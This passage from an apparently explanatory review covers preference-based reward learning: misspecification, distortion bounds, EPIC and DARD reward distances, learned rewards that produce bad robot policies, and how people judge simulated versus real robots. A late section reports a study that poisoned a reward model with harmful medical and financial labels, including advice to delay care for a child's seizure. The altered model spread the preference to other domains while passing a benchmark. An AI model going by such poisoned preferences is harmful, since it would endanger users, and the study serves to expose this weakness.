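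The formula also shows why the query distribution does no harm when the model is correct. The true reward makes every divergence zero, so their weighted average is zero whatever the weights. Pukdee and colleagues state this as Corollary 5.3, which guarantees correct probabilities only for pairs that have some chance of appearing in a query.

A test of the prediction used a made-up set of 16 items and two sets of answers. One set of answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other departed from it in a way that left the projection unchanged. As the number of answers rose from 128 to 131,072, both fits approached the same reward. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second.

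Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, had already proved a similar result for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on the answers, and the change in each response's probability acts as its reward. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model has a single parameter α and can only represent the rewards α, −α and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, α must be close to 1 to match their true difference, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best. If the comparisons are mostly between the first two, α is about −0.5 and the best response ranks first.

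The usual loss for fitting a Bradley–Terry score weights pairs by frequency, but other fitting methods do not. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) first estimates the log-odds for each pair, then finds the scores that fit them best by least squares, weighting every pair equally. For the speed example, this gives a slope of 0 whatever the mixture. But equal weighting is no closer to deployment unless pairs also occur equally often there. Importance weighting is instead meant to make the weights match the target distribution.

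### A reward of its own for every response

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem remains even when the reward need not be linear and every response gets its own freely chosen score. In the paper's setting, both responses in a query are drawn independently from the same distribution. Proposition 2 shows that the best Bradley–Terry scores then reproduce each response's average win rate against that distribution. The predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong, provided the errors cancel on average.

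Theorem 2 follows from this. If the fit gives the wrong probability for response A against response B, then making B more common in the queries and everything else rarer gives that pair more weight in A's average win rate. The errors no longer cancel, so the old scores can't be the best fit. Whenever the best Bradley–Terry reward gets even one pair wrong, another sampling distribution over the same responses leads to a different reward.

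### Disagreement among people

Disagreement among rational people is enough to cause this. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three people each rank three responses consistently: A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function can't score A above B, B above C and C above A at once, so the fitted reward depends on the queries. If C appears more often than the other two, B gets the highest reward, because most of the three prefer B to C.

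*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model need not follow it as a group. In its example, two equally common types of user compare three responses. One type gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. It beats the first response in 50.2% of comparisons. But the first response beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52% of the time, so comparisons with the third favour the first. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% is enough to rank the first response highest.

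They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each of four answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and computed how often each answer would win a comparison. With uniform sampling, every group ranked the winning answer second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the winner. Respondents didn't compare pairs of answers, so the result shows that realistic disagreement is large enough to cause the effect, but not how often it happens in preference datasets.

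### How much the sampling of pairs can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a quantity called distortion. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, where β sets how reliably people pick the one they like better. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the policy gives people half the average utility they could have had.

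Some loss is unavoidable. If each person answers one query, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited answers. If people pick the worst option over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. The standard method, which fits one reward and trains a policy on it, has a distortion of at most the square of this, about 5.5, when the two responses in a query come independently from one distribution and the policy may choose any response.

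Developers usually constrain the policy to stay close to a *reference policy*, typically the language model before this training. Theorem 6 shows that, under this constraint, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses a mismatch between the responses that dominate the queries and those the policy can produce.

In a version with a coffee robot, the simulator has a wide corridor, a detour and a tight squeeze past someone's chair. For 96% of people, the corridor is worth 1, the detour 0.22 and the squeeze 0. The other 4% are in a hurry, and for them the squeeze is worth 1 and the other two routes 0. At β = 4.6, people choose the detour over the corridor 4.6% of the time, but they choose the squeeze over the corridor 4.9% of the time because those in a hurry almost always pick it. If only one query in 400 compares the detour with the squeeze and the rest compare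 one of them with the corridor, the squeeze gets a slightly higher reward than the detour. This does no harm in the simulator, where the corridor has the highest reward. But in a house without a corridor, the robot will squeeze past the chair, although people would choose the detour over the squeeze 70% of the time and the detour's average utility is five times as high.

Distortion can be worse when the two responses in a query are chosen together. Theorem 9 shows that for some distributions over pairs, the standard method's distortion has no upper limit at any β. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that shows new and highly ranked models more often. Active learning also chooses the two responses together, so the guarantee for independent sampling doesn't cover it. However, the theorem proves only that such distributions exist,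 and nobody has shown that the usual active methods produce them.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) makes the exponential case look less alarming by tracing it to a mismatch between the distribution the comparisons are drawn from and the reference policy. The paper analyses a version of the standard method that clips extreme rewards. In a representative range of constraint strengths, this version's distortion grows roughly as βB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, the method comes within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss. This helps a developer who samples comparisons from the model about to be trained, but it doesn't help much when the comparisons come from a simulator that differs from the house.

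Another solution is to drop the single reward. Munos and colleagues train a model that compares the two responses jointly, as Robometer does with videos, and then look for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. With unlimited data, the model learns each pair's preference probability separately, regardless of how often that pair appears. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method reaches the unavoidable limit for any distribution that gives every pair some chance of appearing. In the house example, a robot trained this way would take the detour, though the method still needs some answers about detours and squeezes.

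### Is a large neural network flexible enough?

Ge and colleagues argue that correct model classes are increasingly realistic, because modern networks are so expressive that they can approximate almost any true relationship. For the speed example this is a good reply. Give the learner a second feature, x², so that its reward is w₁x + w₂x². The two kinds of query then require

$$w_1 + w_2 = 3, \qquad w_1 + 7w_2 = -3,$$

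and the only solution is w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −1, the true reward. Any mixture that includes both pairs leads there eventually.

Queries about speeds 0 and 1 alone don't supply the second equation. The rewards 3x and 4x − x² fit the answers equally well, but at speed 4 they give 12 and 0. The more flexible model is no longer misspecified, but these answers don't determine the reward.

A network that can give each speed its own reward needs even more coverage. It could add 10 to the rewards of speeds 3 and 4 without changing any prediction, because no query compares either of them with 0 or 1. The quadratic couldn't do this. A query comparing 1 with 3, which people should find equally good, would rule out this shift. But speed 2, the best one, would still not appear in any query, so the answers wouldn't determine its reward.

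Pukdee and colleagues capture this with a *connectivity* score. For each pair of rewards in the model class, they divide the average squared disagreement on the query pairs by the disagreement on the target distribution. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio, so it is zero if two rewards agree on every query but differ in deployment. Their bound on the learned reward's error is inversely proportional to connectivity (Theorem 6.7). Enlarging the model class adds more pairs of rewards to compare, so connectivity can fall but cannot rise. A more flexible class reduces misspecification but makes coverage more important.

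Even when a flexible model class contains the truth and has adequate coverage, ordinary fitting may not be optimal. The theorem from Ge and colleagues applies to models with a fixed number of parameters. They cite a 2023 result by Ma and others in which ordinary fitting is provably suboptimal under covariate shift for kernel methods, a more flexible family.

A larger network doesn't help with disagreement either. No network that assigns one reward to each response can fit the preferences of the three people with circular preferences. The network would need to know who is asking. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that services with user accounts often have this information, in the form of custom instructions and saved memories. A household robot might recognise the person it serves, but visitors would be harder to recognise.

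Evidence from real language models is consistent with this explanation but doesn't settle it. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four rewards on the same held-out comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The reward trained on UltraFeedback got 82% right, the one trained on SHP got 78%, and the two trained on safety-focused datasets got 74% and 75%. The safety datasets had much lower connectivity to the test comparisons. But a linear reward on fixed features is far less flexible than a fully trained network, and the datasets also differ in whose judgements they record, so the gap could come from coverage, misspecification or people wanting different things.

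## How is failure measured, and what do experiments show?

Developers usually check a learned reward by measuring its held-out preference accuracy. They set aside some answered comparisons before fitting, then count how often the fitted reward gives the higher score to the trajectory that people chose. The 82% that Pukdee and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback is a held-out preference accuracy.

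Held-out comparisons normally come from the same query distribution as the training comparisons, so they can't reveal an error that appears only in deployment. In the speed-and-tilt example, people choose the slow simulated trip over the fast one 69% of the time. The true reward and its rival both rank the slow trip higher, so both are 69% accurate. In the house, the true reward is 60% accurate and the rival is 40% accurate.

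Even the true reward loses nine points of accuracy in this move, because the two house trips are closer in value and people choose between them less consistently. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a reward has failed only if something else, such as a reward fitted to answers about the house, predicts the new choices better.

Accuracy also counts every pair equally, whereas training pushes a policy towards the trajectories with the highest scores. Suppose a reward ranks 999 of 1,000 trajectories correctly relative to each other but gives the highest score to the worst one, in which the robot throws the cup. Only 0.2% of pairs are ranked wrongly, but a robot trained on this reward throws the cup every time.

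### Training a new policy from scratch

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a policy trains alongside the reward function and supplies the clips that people compare. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this policy the *sampler*. To test the finished reward function, they freeze it and use it to train a new, randomly initialised policy, which they call the *relearner*.

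A sampler can do well on a reward that is mostly wrong because people keep correcting its bad behaviour during training, so the reward only has to be right near what the sampler currently does. A relearner starts with random movements and may pass through behaviour that few comparisons covered.

Gleave and colleagues had already seen this with AIRL, which learns a reward from demonstrations by training a classifier. In their simulated maze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Policies trained alongside two versions of AIRL's reward scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, while a new policy trained on a reward learned from synthetic preference comparisons scored −5.6.

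A policy trained on a learned reward can also perform badly because the training failed. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, rule this out by using the learned reward to score both the bad policy and a good policy trained on the true reward. If the bad policy scores higher, training successfully optimized the learned reward, and the fault is in the reward itself.

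### EPIC distance

Training policies is slow, and each policy tests the reward only on the behaviour it produces. Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards directly. Adding potential shaping to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal, so two rewards that differ only in these ways should have a distance of zero. EPIC does this in three steps.

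The first step, canonicalisation, removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here m(x) is the average reward of a random move out of state x, and m̄ is the average of m(x) over random states. A random move takes a random action and ends in a random state, even if that transition is physically impossible. The experimenter chooses the distributions of states and actions.

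The kitchen, hallway and sofa from earlier show how this works. The hallway has a potential of 2, the other two places have 0, γ is 0.9, and the reward apart from the shaping is zero. Entering the hallway from the kitchen then earns 1.8. If all three places are equally likely, a random move out of the hallway earns −1.4 on average, a random move out of the kitchen earns 0.6, and a random move from anywhere earns −1/15. The canonical reward for entering the hallway is

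$$1.8 + 0.9 \times (-1.4) - 0.6 - 0.9 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{15}\right) = 0,$$

so the shaping has disappeared.

The second step samples transitions from a *coverage distribution* and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores added constants and positive multiples. The third step converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71, and exactly opposed rewards 1.

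The answer can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. The true reward and the rival from the speed-and-tilt example can illustrate this if we treat each of the four trips as a single step from the same starting state, which leaves no shaping to remove.

| Coverage distribution | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator trips only | 1 | 0 |
| Half simulator, half house | 0.10 | 0.67 |
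| House trips only | −1 | 1 |

The same two rewards are identical by one measurement and opposite by another, so the choice of coverage also matters when researchers use such distances to choose queries, as Ellis and colleagues do.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a "mirage" reward, which they built to fool the method. It equals the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does. The mirage's distance to the true reward was 0.017 with coverage from random movement and 0.00005 with coverage from the expert. By both measurements, it was closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences was. But a policy trained on the mirage scored −30.4, as badly as the AIRL relearners. Mixing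 random and expert movement raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

The ordinary learned rewards in that experiment were much less sensitive to the coverage distribution. Each one's distance changed by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and their ranking stayed the same. The mirage is an extreme case, but a policy in training is quite likely to find such a spot if one exists.

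EPIC also comes with a guarantee about behaviour. Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Theorem 4.9 bounds the *regret*, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for R̂ instead of the best policy for R:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R, \hat R)$$

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what those two policies do. If a robot squeezes past a chair at some step with probability one half, and that transition appears once in 1,000 draws from the coverage distribution, K must be at least 500. If the transition never appears, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound holds for any dynamics, including those of a house that differs from the simulator, but choosing the coverage distribution requires knowing roughly what the robot will do there.

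A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that a robot will behave badly. For example, if its actions had no effect on where it ended up, every reward would do equally well. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC is half the ordinary distance between the two canonical rewards after scaling each to length 1, and proposes a related family of distances. The *STARC* distances bound worst-case regret from below as well as above, so a large one implies high worst-case regret.

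### Leaving out impossible moves

In the example, one of the three random moves out of the kitchen goes straight to the sofa, which no robot can do in a single step. This is harmless if someone wrote the reward by hand. But a neural network trained on real movement has no such jumps in its training data, so it scores them more or less arbitrarily, and EPIC includes those scores in its average.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the random next states with ones that a model of the dynamics predicts. Their distance, DARD, uses

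$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, n(s,s'),$$

where m_T(x) is the average reward of a move out of x when the action is random but the model predicts the next state. The last term, n(s, s′), is the average reward of a move from a state that can follow s to a state that can follow s′. Those two states may not be consecutive, but they are at least close to each other. Shaping still cancels. Correlation and conversion work as in EPIC.

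To test how much impossible transitions matter, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Policies trained on it performed as well as any others in the experiment.

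EPIC and DARD also ranked learned rewards differently. In a simulated arm task, policies trained on a reward learned from preferences had an average return of 33, while policies trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical reward labels had an average return of 82. With coverage from random actions, EPIC placed the preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the fitted reward. DARD correctly placed the fitted reward closer, at 0.050 against 0.064.

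DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes tiny steps and the reward changes smoothly, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the real differences. The move from simulator to house raises a more basic problem, because Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics will stay similar in deployment. With simulator trips as coverage and the simulator as the dynamics model, DARD would never score a fast trip with a level cup, and it would give the speed-and-tilt rival a distance of zero. Some moves that are impossible in the simulator, like teleporting to the sofa, are irrelevant everywhere, but others become possible in the house, and telling them apart takes a model of the house.

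Both distances also need a true reward to compare against, but people learn rewards because they can't write the true one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a very large set of human answers. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a distance measured against the stand-in is off by at most 0.05. But nobody can verify that the stand-in is that close without knowing the true reward.

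### A broken reward can still train a good policy

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted neural networks to the true reward on transitions from an expert policy, which should be easier than learning from people's comparisons. They then examined which pixels affected the networks' output and what happened when the scene changed.

In one environment, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal block that appears in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere and 1 if not. This matches the true reward in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When Michaud and colleagues deleted the goal from the image, the output was close to 1. When they showed the agent standing on one goal with a second goal in the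 other corner, the output was close to 0.

They then built an environment that always had two goals. Reaching one now earned about 0 instead of 1, and other moves earned slightly less than 0. Yet a policy trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would be catastrophic, adding an object that removes all the goals when touched, but they did not test it.

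The results on Atari games are similar. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display, which changes the moment a point is won. Hiding the display made the reward much noisier. Policies trained on the learned reward got 41% of the return of policies trained on the true reward when the score was visible, and 58% when it was hidden. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, so the learned reward tracked the ball instead, and hiding the score left its output unchanged. Policies trained on the learned reward got 39% of the true-reward policies' return with the score visible and 35% with it hidden.

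A large change in a reward function's output after a distribution shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reward function has failed. A small change can do more harm. For example, swapping the scores of a robot's two best routes barely changes the output but makes the robot choose the wrong route.

### High accuracy and bad policies

Tien and colleagues tested learned rewards on simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding various amounts of noise to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. For each task, they fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons, then trained new policies with the network as the reward function.

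| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the scores were 45 and 3. Policy training had therefore worked, and the learned rewards were wrong.

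In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon's signed position along that line predicted the answers as well as the distance did, and the network used the signed position. It therefore gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the person's head than to one at the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. One comparison between those two positions would have contradicted this reward, but 52,000 comparisons of ordinary attempts did not. That many comparisons could have come from pairing only about 324 trajectories, so the behaviour was probably much less varied than the number of answers would imply.

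In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and on effort, but the network also received the joint angles and speeds, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. Fast states in the training data happened to have slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This hardly affected accuracy within the training range, but a policy can increase speed far beyond that range, where even a small weight adds a lot to the predicted reward. Removing distractors one by one improved the reaching policy almost linearly. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the true reward does depend on the feature that was misused there.

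Leaving out an important feature was worse. In one version of the feeding task, the reward network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward network needed to observe the food but the policy did not.

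When simulated raters sometimes made errors, choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking the better trajectory, the learned rewards had held-out accuracy at least as high but produced far worse policies. In one comparison, rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

Tien and colleagues also measured EPIC distances for these noisy rewards. Rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect answers when coverage came from the trajectories used to learn the reward, but further away when it came from trajectories generated while training a policy on the reward. This is the same reversal as in the speed-and-tilt table, but with learned networks instead of an artificial rival. The simulator's physics never changed, so the reversal came from policy-induced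 shift alone.

### More practice, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes relearning fail. In their main experiment, a simulated two-legged runner learned from synthetic preferences. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of questions, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

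Training the samplers for longer improved them but made the relearners perform worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled sampler fills the dataset with good runs, so the reward learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running. It would then have little data on how to get from stumbling to running, and a new policy starts by stumbling. They base this hypothesis on the spread of returns in example datasets. They saw no such effect in a much simpler environment with few states.

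If this holds for robots, collecting preferences only on skilled behaviour is a problem. For example, a coffee robot that carries cups almost perfectly in the simulator generates queries about almost perfect trips. When a draught or a heavier cup makes the real robot wobble, the learned reward has to score wobbles, although people have given very few preferences about them.

Another cause did appear in the simple environment, which had two rooms joined by a doorway and a reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the data included little from the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes scored parts of the outer room higher than anywhere in the inner one. Some relearners went to those parts and got a true return near zero. Averaging five networks lowered these spurious peaks, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed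 about equally well with one network or five, so the difference was visible only after retraining.

### Reward models for language in 2026

Reward models for language are trained on far more data than the networks in these experiments, but they show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar comparisons. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether reward models can follow the preferences of different users. They started from 1,097 requests in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each in different styles. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that response the best of the four. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

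Across 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70% on pairs, where guessing gets 50%, and 49% on picking the right response out of four, where guessing gets 25%. The right response must beat each of the other three to be picked. If errors were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would manage this only 34% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster on particular prompts. A language model trained by DPO and then used as a reward model got only 55% of pairs right.

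This is a fair test of covariate shift because each prompt states what the user wants, and so has a right answer, and the reward model has probably seen few prompts like it. But Zhou and Li set the right answers when they built the test. Language models wrote and checked the material, and people inspected a 20% sample. Some of the errors may therefore be cases where real users would disagree with the label.

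Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately moved a reward model between subject areas. They further trained an open reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs of responses giving either medical or financial advice, with the harmful response in each pair labelled as better. One pair concerns a two-year-old who has had a first seizure with a fever. The response labelled as better says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the other says a doctor must see the child that day.

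The researchers tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight areas, written by a different language model. The original reward model never scored the harmful response higher. After the medical training, it did so in 86% of pairs from the seven other areas, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for home repairs. After the financial training, the figure was 97%. A control model trained on 1,000 medical pairs to favour the politer of two sound responses scored the harmful response higher in about 10% of all pairs.

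The model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, dropped only slightly. It fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical training and to 79.0% after the financial training, both still above the 77.9% of another well-regarded, unaltered reward model. Someone who downloaded the altered model and checked only its overall score would have no reason to reject it.

The harmful preference did not spread everywhere. On pairs about open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the altered models scored the harmful response higher in 17% and 37% of cases. Most results come from single training runs on two reward models from one developer, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the altered rewards. The errors also came from deliberately bad labels, not from an ordinary mismatch between training and deployment. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a mistake in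 one setting will stay there. Answers about a simulated kitchen may well affect how a large model scores behavior in a real hospital corridor, for better or worse.

### Has anyone tested the reward itself on a real robot?

There is little direct evidence on how well learned rewards transfer from simulation to the real world. The experiments above use only simulations or text, and the robot experiments that do make this transfer mostly test something else.

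Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward network on comparisons from earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new task after a few more comparisons. They trained policies on the adapted reward in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm. On two reaching goals, the arm ended about 6 cm from the target, compared with 11 and 13 cm for an earlier method called PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it missed by 19 and 6 cm, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE.

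Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use preferences to learn a correction to a rough hand-written reward, such as the distance between gripper and object. They trained policies in simulation with synthetic preferences, then moved them to a real Franka arm without further training. At the last checkpoint, the arm succeeded in 100% of reaching attempts, 95% of pushes and 95% of attempts to pick up an object and carry it to a target. PEBBLE's success rates on the same tasks were 95%, 90% and 0%.

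These are real achievements, but in both cases researchers transferred only the policy to the real robot. They did not use the learned reward to rank real trajectories. The speed-and-tilt rival would pass this kind of test because it equals the true reward on every simulated trip. Training on either reward therefore gives the same policy, which behaves the same way in the house.

A successful transfer may be all that matters to a developer who intends to discard the reward after training. It isn't enough if the robot will keep learning in the house, use the reward to choose between plans, or rely on it to detect its own mistakes, because the reward then has to score trajectories that the simulator could not produce. Hejna and Sadigh say that the value of adapting a reward under larger shifts, including sim-to-real transfer, "remains in question". Two papers can't show how often researchers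 skip this test, but they show that a successful hardware demonstration doesn't mean anyone ran it.

Tian and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared three robot reward models with human rankings of real trajectories. Agreement was much lower for tool use than for picking up and placing objects. Both kinds of task were real, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy a reward loses when it moves from a simulator to the real world. Measuring that would take one reward fitted to preferences collected in simulation, people's comparisons of both simulated and real trajectories, and a second reward fitted to preferences collected on real trajectories to show what accuracy was achievable. None of the robot experiments described here included all three.

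## Do people judge simulated and real behaviour alike?

A reward learned from people's answers about simulated behaviour carries over to a real robot only if they would give the same answers about the same behaviour in the house. The covariate shift model assumes that they would. Researchers who study how people react to robots have tested similar assumptions for two decades, because they also prefer showing a video to running a robot. Most of their experiments measure comfort or trust, and few ask people to compare trajectories.

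That limits what the experiments can show about learned rewards. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so if a real robot makes people one point more uneasy whatever it does, its ratings drop but no comparison changes. The learned reward goes wrong only if the real setting affects some trajectories more than others.

### Robots in the room and robots on a screen

One early trial did ask for choices, and used a real robot. Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, had a robot bring a TV remote control to a seated person from the front, the left or the right. Fifteen people experienced this live and also watched videos of an actor in the same chair. Fourteen named a favourite direction both times:

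| | Video: front | Video: left | Video: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live: front | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Live: left | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Live: right | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Only 8 of the 14 participants (57%) chose the same direction live and on video, although the totals were identical: one vote for the front, six for the left and seven for the right. That agreement is weak, because shuffling the video answers at random among the participants would still produce a match 44% of the time. Woods and colleagues found no significant difference between live and video, but their test only detects switching that goes more one way than the other, and here the switches balanced exactly.

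Agreement on the least preferred direction was higher, at 85%. But nearly everyone disliked the frontal approach, so random shuffling would give 74%.

Woods and colleagues attribute most of the switching to people having no strong preference between left and right. This switching would look the same as Bradley–Terry noise, and it would hardly change a reward fitted to everyone's answers together, though it might change one fitted to a single person's answers.

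The same group then ran a larger trial with 42 people, which Walters, Lohse and colleagues summarise in *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*. Both live and on video, people disliked the robot approaching from the front when they were sitting or had their back to a wall, but accepted it when standing in the open. This is better evidence for video, because the videos reproduced how preferences changed between situations. Walters and colleagues still expect video to work less well the more a task requires the person and the robot to respond to each other.

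Later experiments mostly collected ratings. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) showed 120 people a scripted conversation between an actor and a humanoid robot, either live, in a virtual reality (VR) headset, or on a 3D or 2D screen. People rated the live robot as more immediate than the one on the 2D screen (4.9 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale). The display had no significant effect on how eerie or likable they found the robot, or on whether they would buy one. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects. The robot also just sat on a stool and talked, so participants had little reason to fear being hit.

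In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024), a robot led people through a laboratory and showed them artworks. Forty people took the tour in person, 40 steered an avatar through a simulated copy, and another 80 watched recordings of one or the other. Neither simulation nor video had a significant overall effect on discomfort.

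Two differences, in opposite directions, came close to significance. When the task was to follow the robot, people who watched a simulated recording reported more discomfort than people with the real robot (2.47 against 2.17 out of 7). In the art task, people who watched a real recording reported less discomfort than people with the real robot (1.71 against 2.06). Tsoi and colleagues recruited the in-person group through flyers and word of mouth and the other three groups online, so some of these differences may come from who took part.

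Filming the real robot instead of rendering it may not help much. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed experiments on social robots and found that people responded differently to a robot in the room than to one on a screen. On a screen, people responded no differently to a physical robot than to a virtual character.

Distance matters most for the coffee robot, but the findings on distance conflict. Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) found that people gave a robot more personal space when it was physically present than when they saw it over live video (*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*). But Rui Li and others (2019) found that people let a real robot come closer than one in VR. People could therefore seem more or less tolerant of a close pass in a simulator than they would be in reality.

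### The same path from another viewpoint

A display can also change how people compare two trajectories by hiding how they differ. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in VR headsets watch a robot drive through a group of pedestrians. Each person saw the scene from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian (whom the robot passed at 0.95 m), and from that of the farthest (2.53 m). On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot significantly more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position, at about 2.7, than from overhead, at about 2.3.

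That alone might not change any comparison, but the viewpoint also affected how people rated a nod. In one version, the robot also slowed down and nodded at the viewer. People watching from overhead rated it equally sociable with and without the nod, at 3.99, while for those watching from nearby the nod raised the rating from 3.50 to 4.48. A reward learned from overhead clips would therefore assign no value to nodding, although the person the robot passes seems to like it. Developers commonly use the overhead view to design and tune navigation. Agrawal and colleagues collected ratings rather than comparisons, and their "nearby" robot was still simulated.

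*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to ordinary preference learning. Each of 31 people compared the same 25 pairs of simulated robot trajectories once in VR, once on a screen from overhead, and once on a screen from the viewpoint of a person in the scene. Their answers in VR matched their overhead answers 69.2% of the time and their first-person answers 68.6% of the time. Their answers in the two screen views matched 67.0% of the time.

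De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display. The numbers don't establish this, because nobody answered the same question twice on the same display. Suppose a person has fixed preferences and picks the better trajectory 80% of the time. Two independent answers to one question then agree with probability

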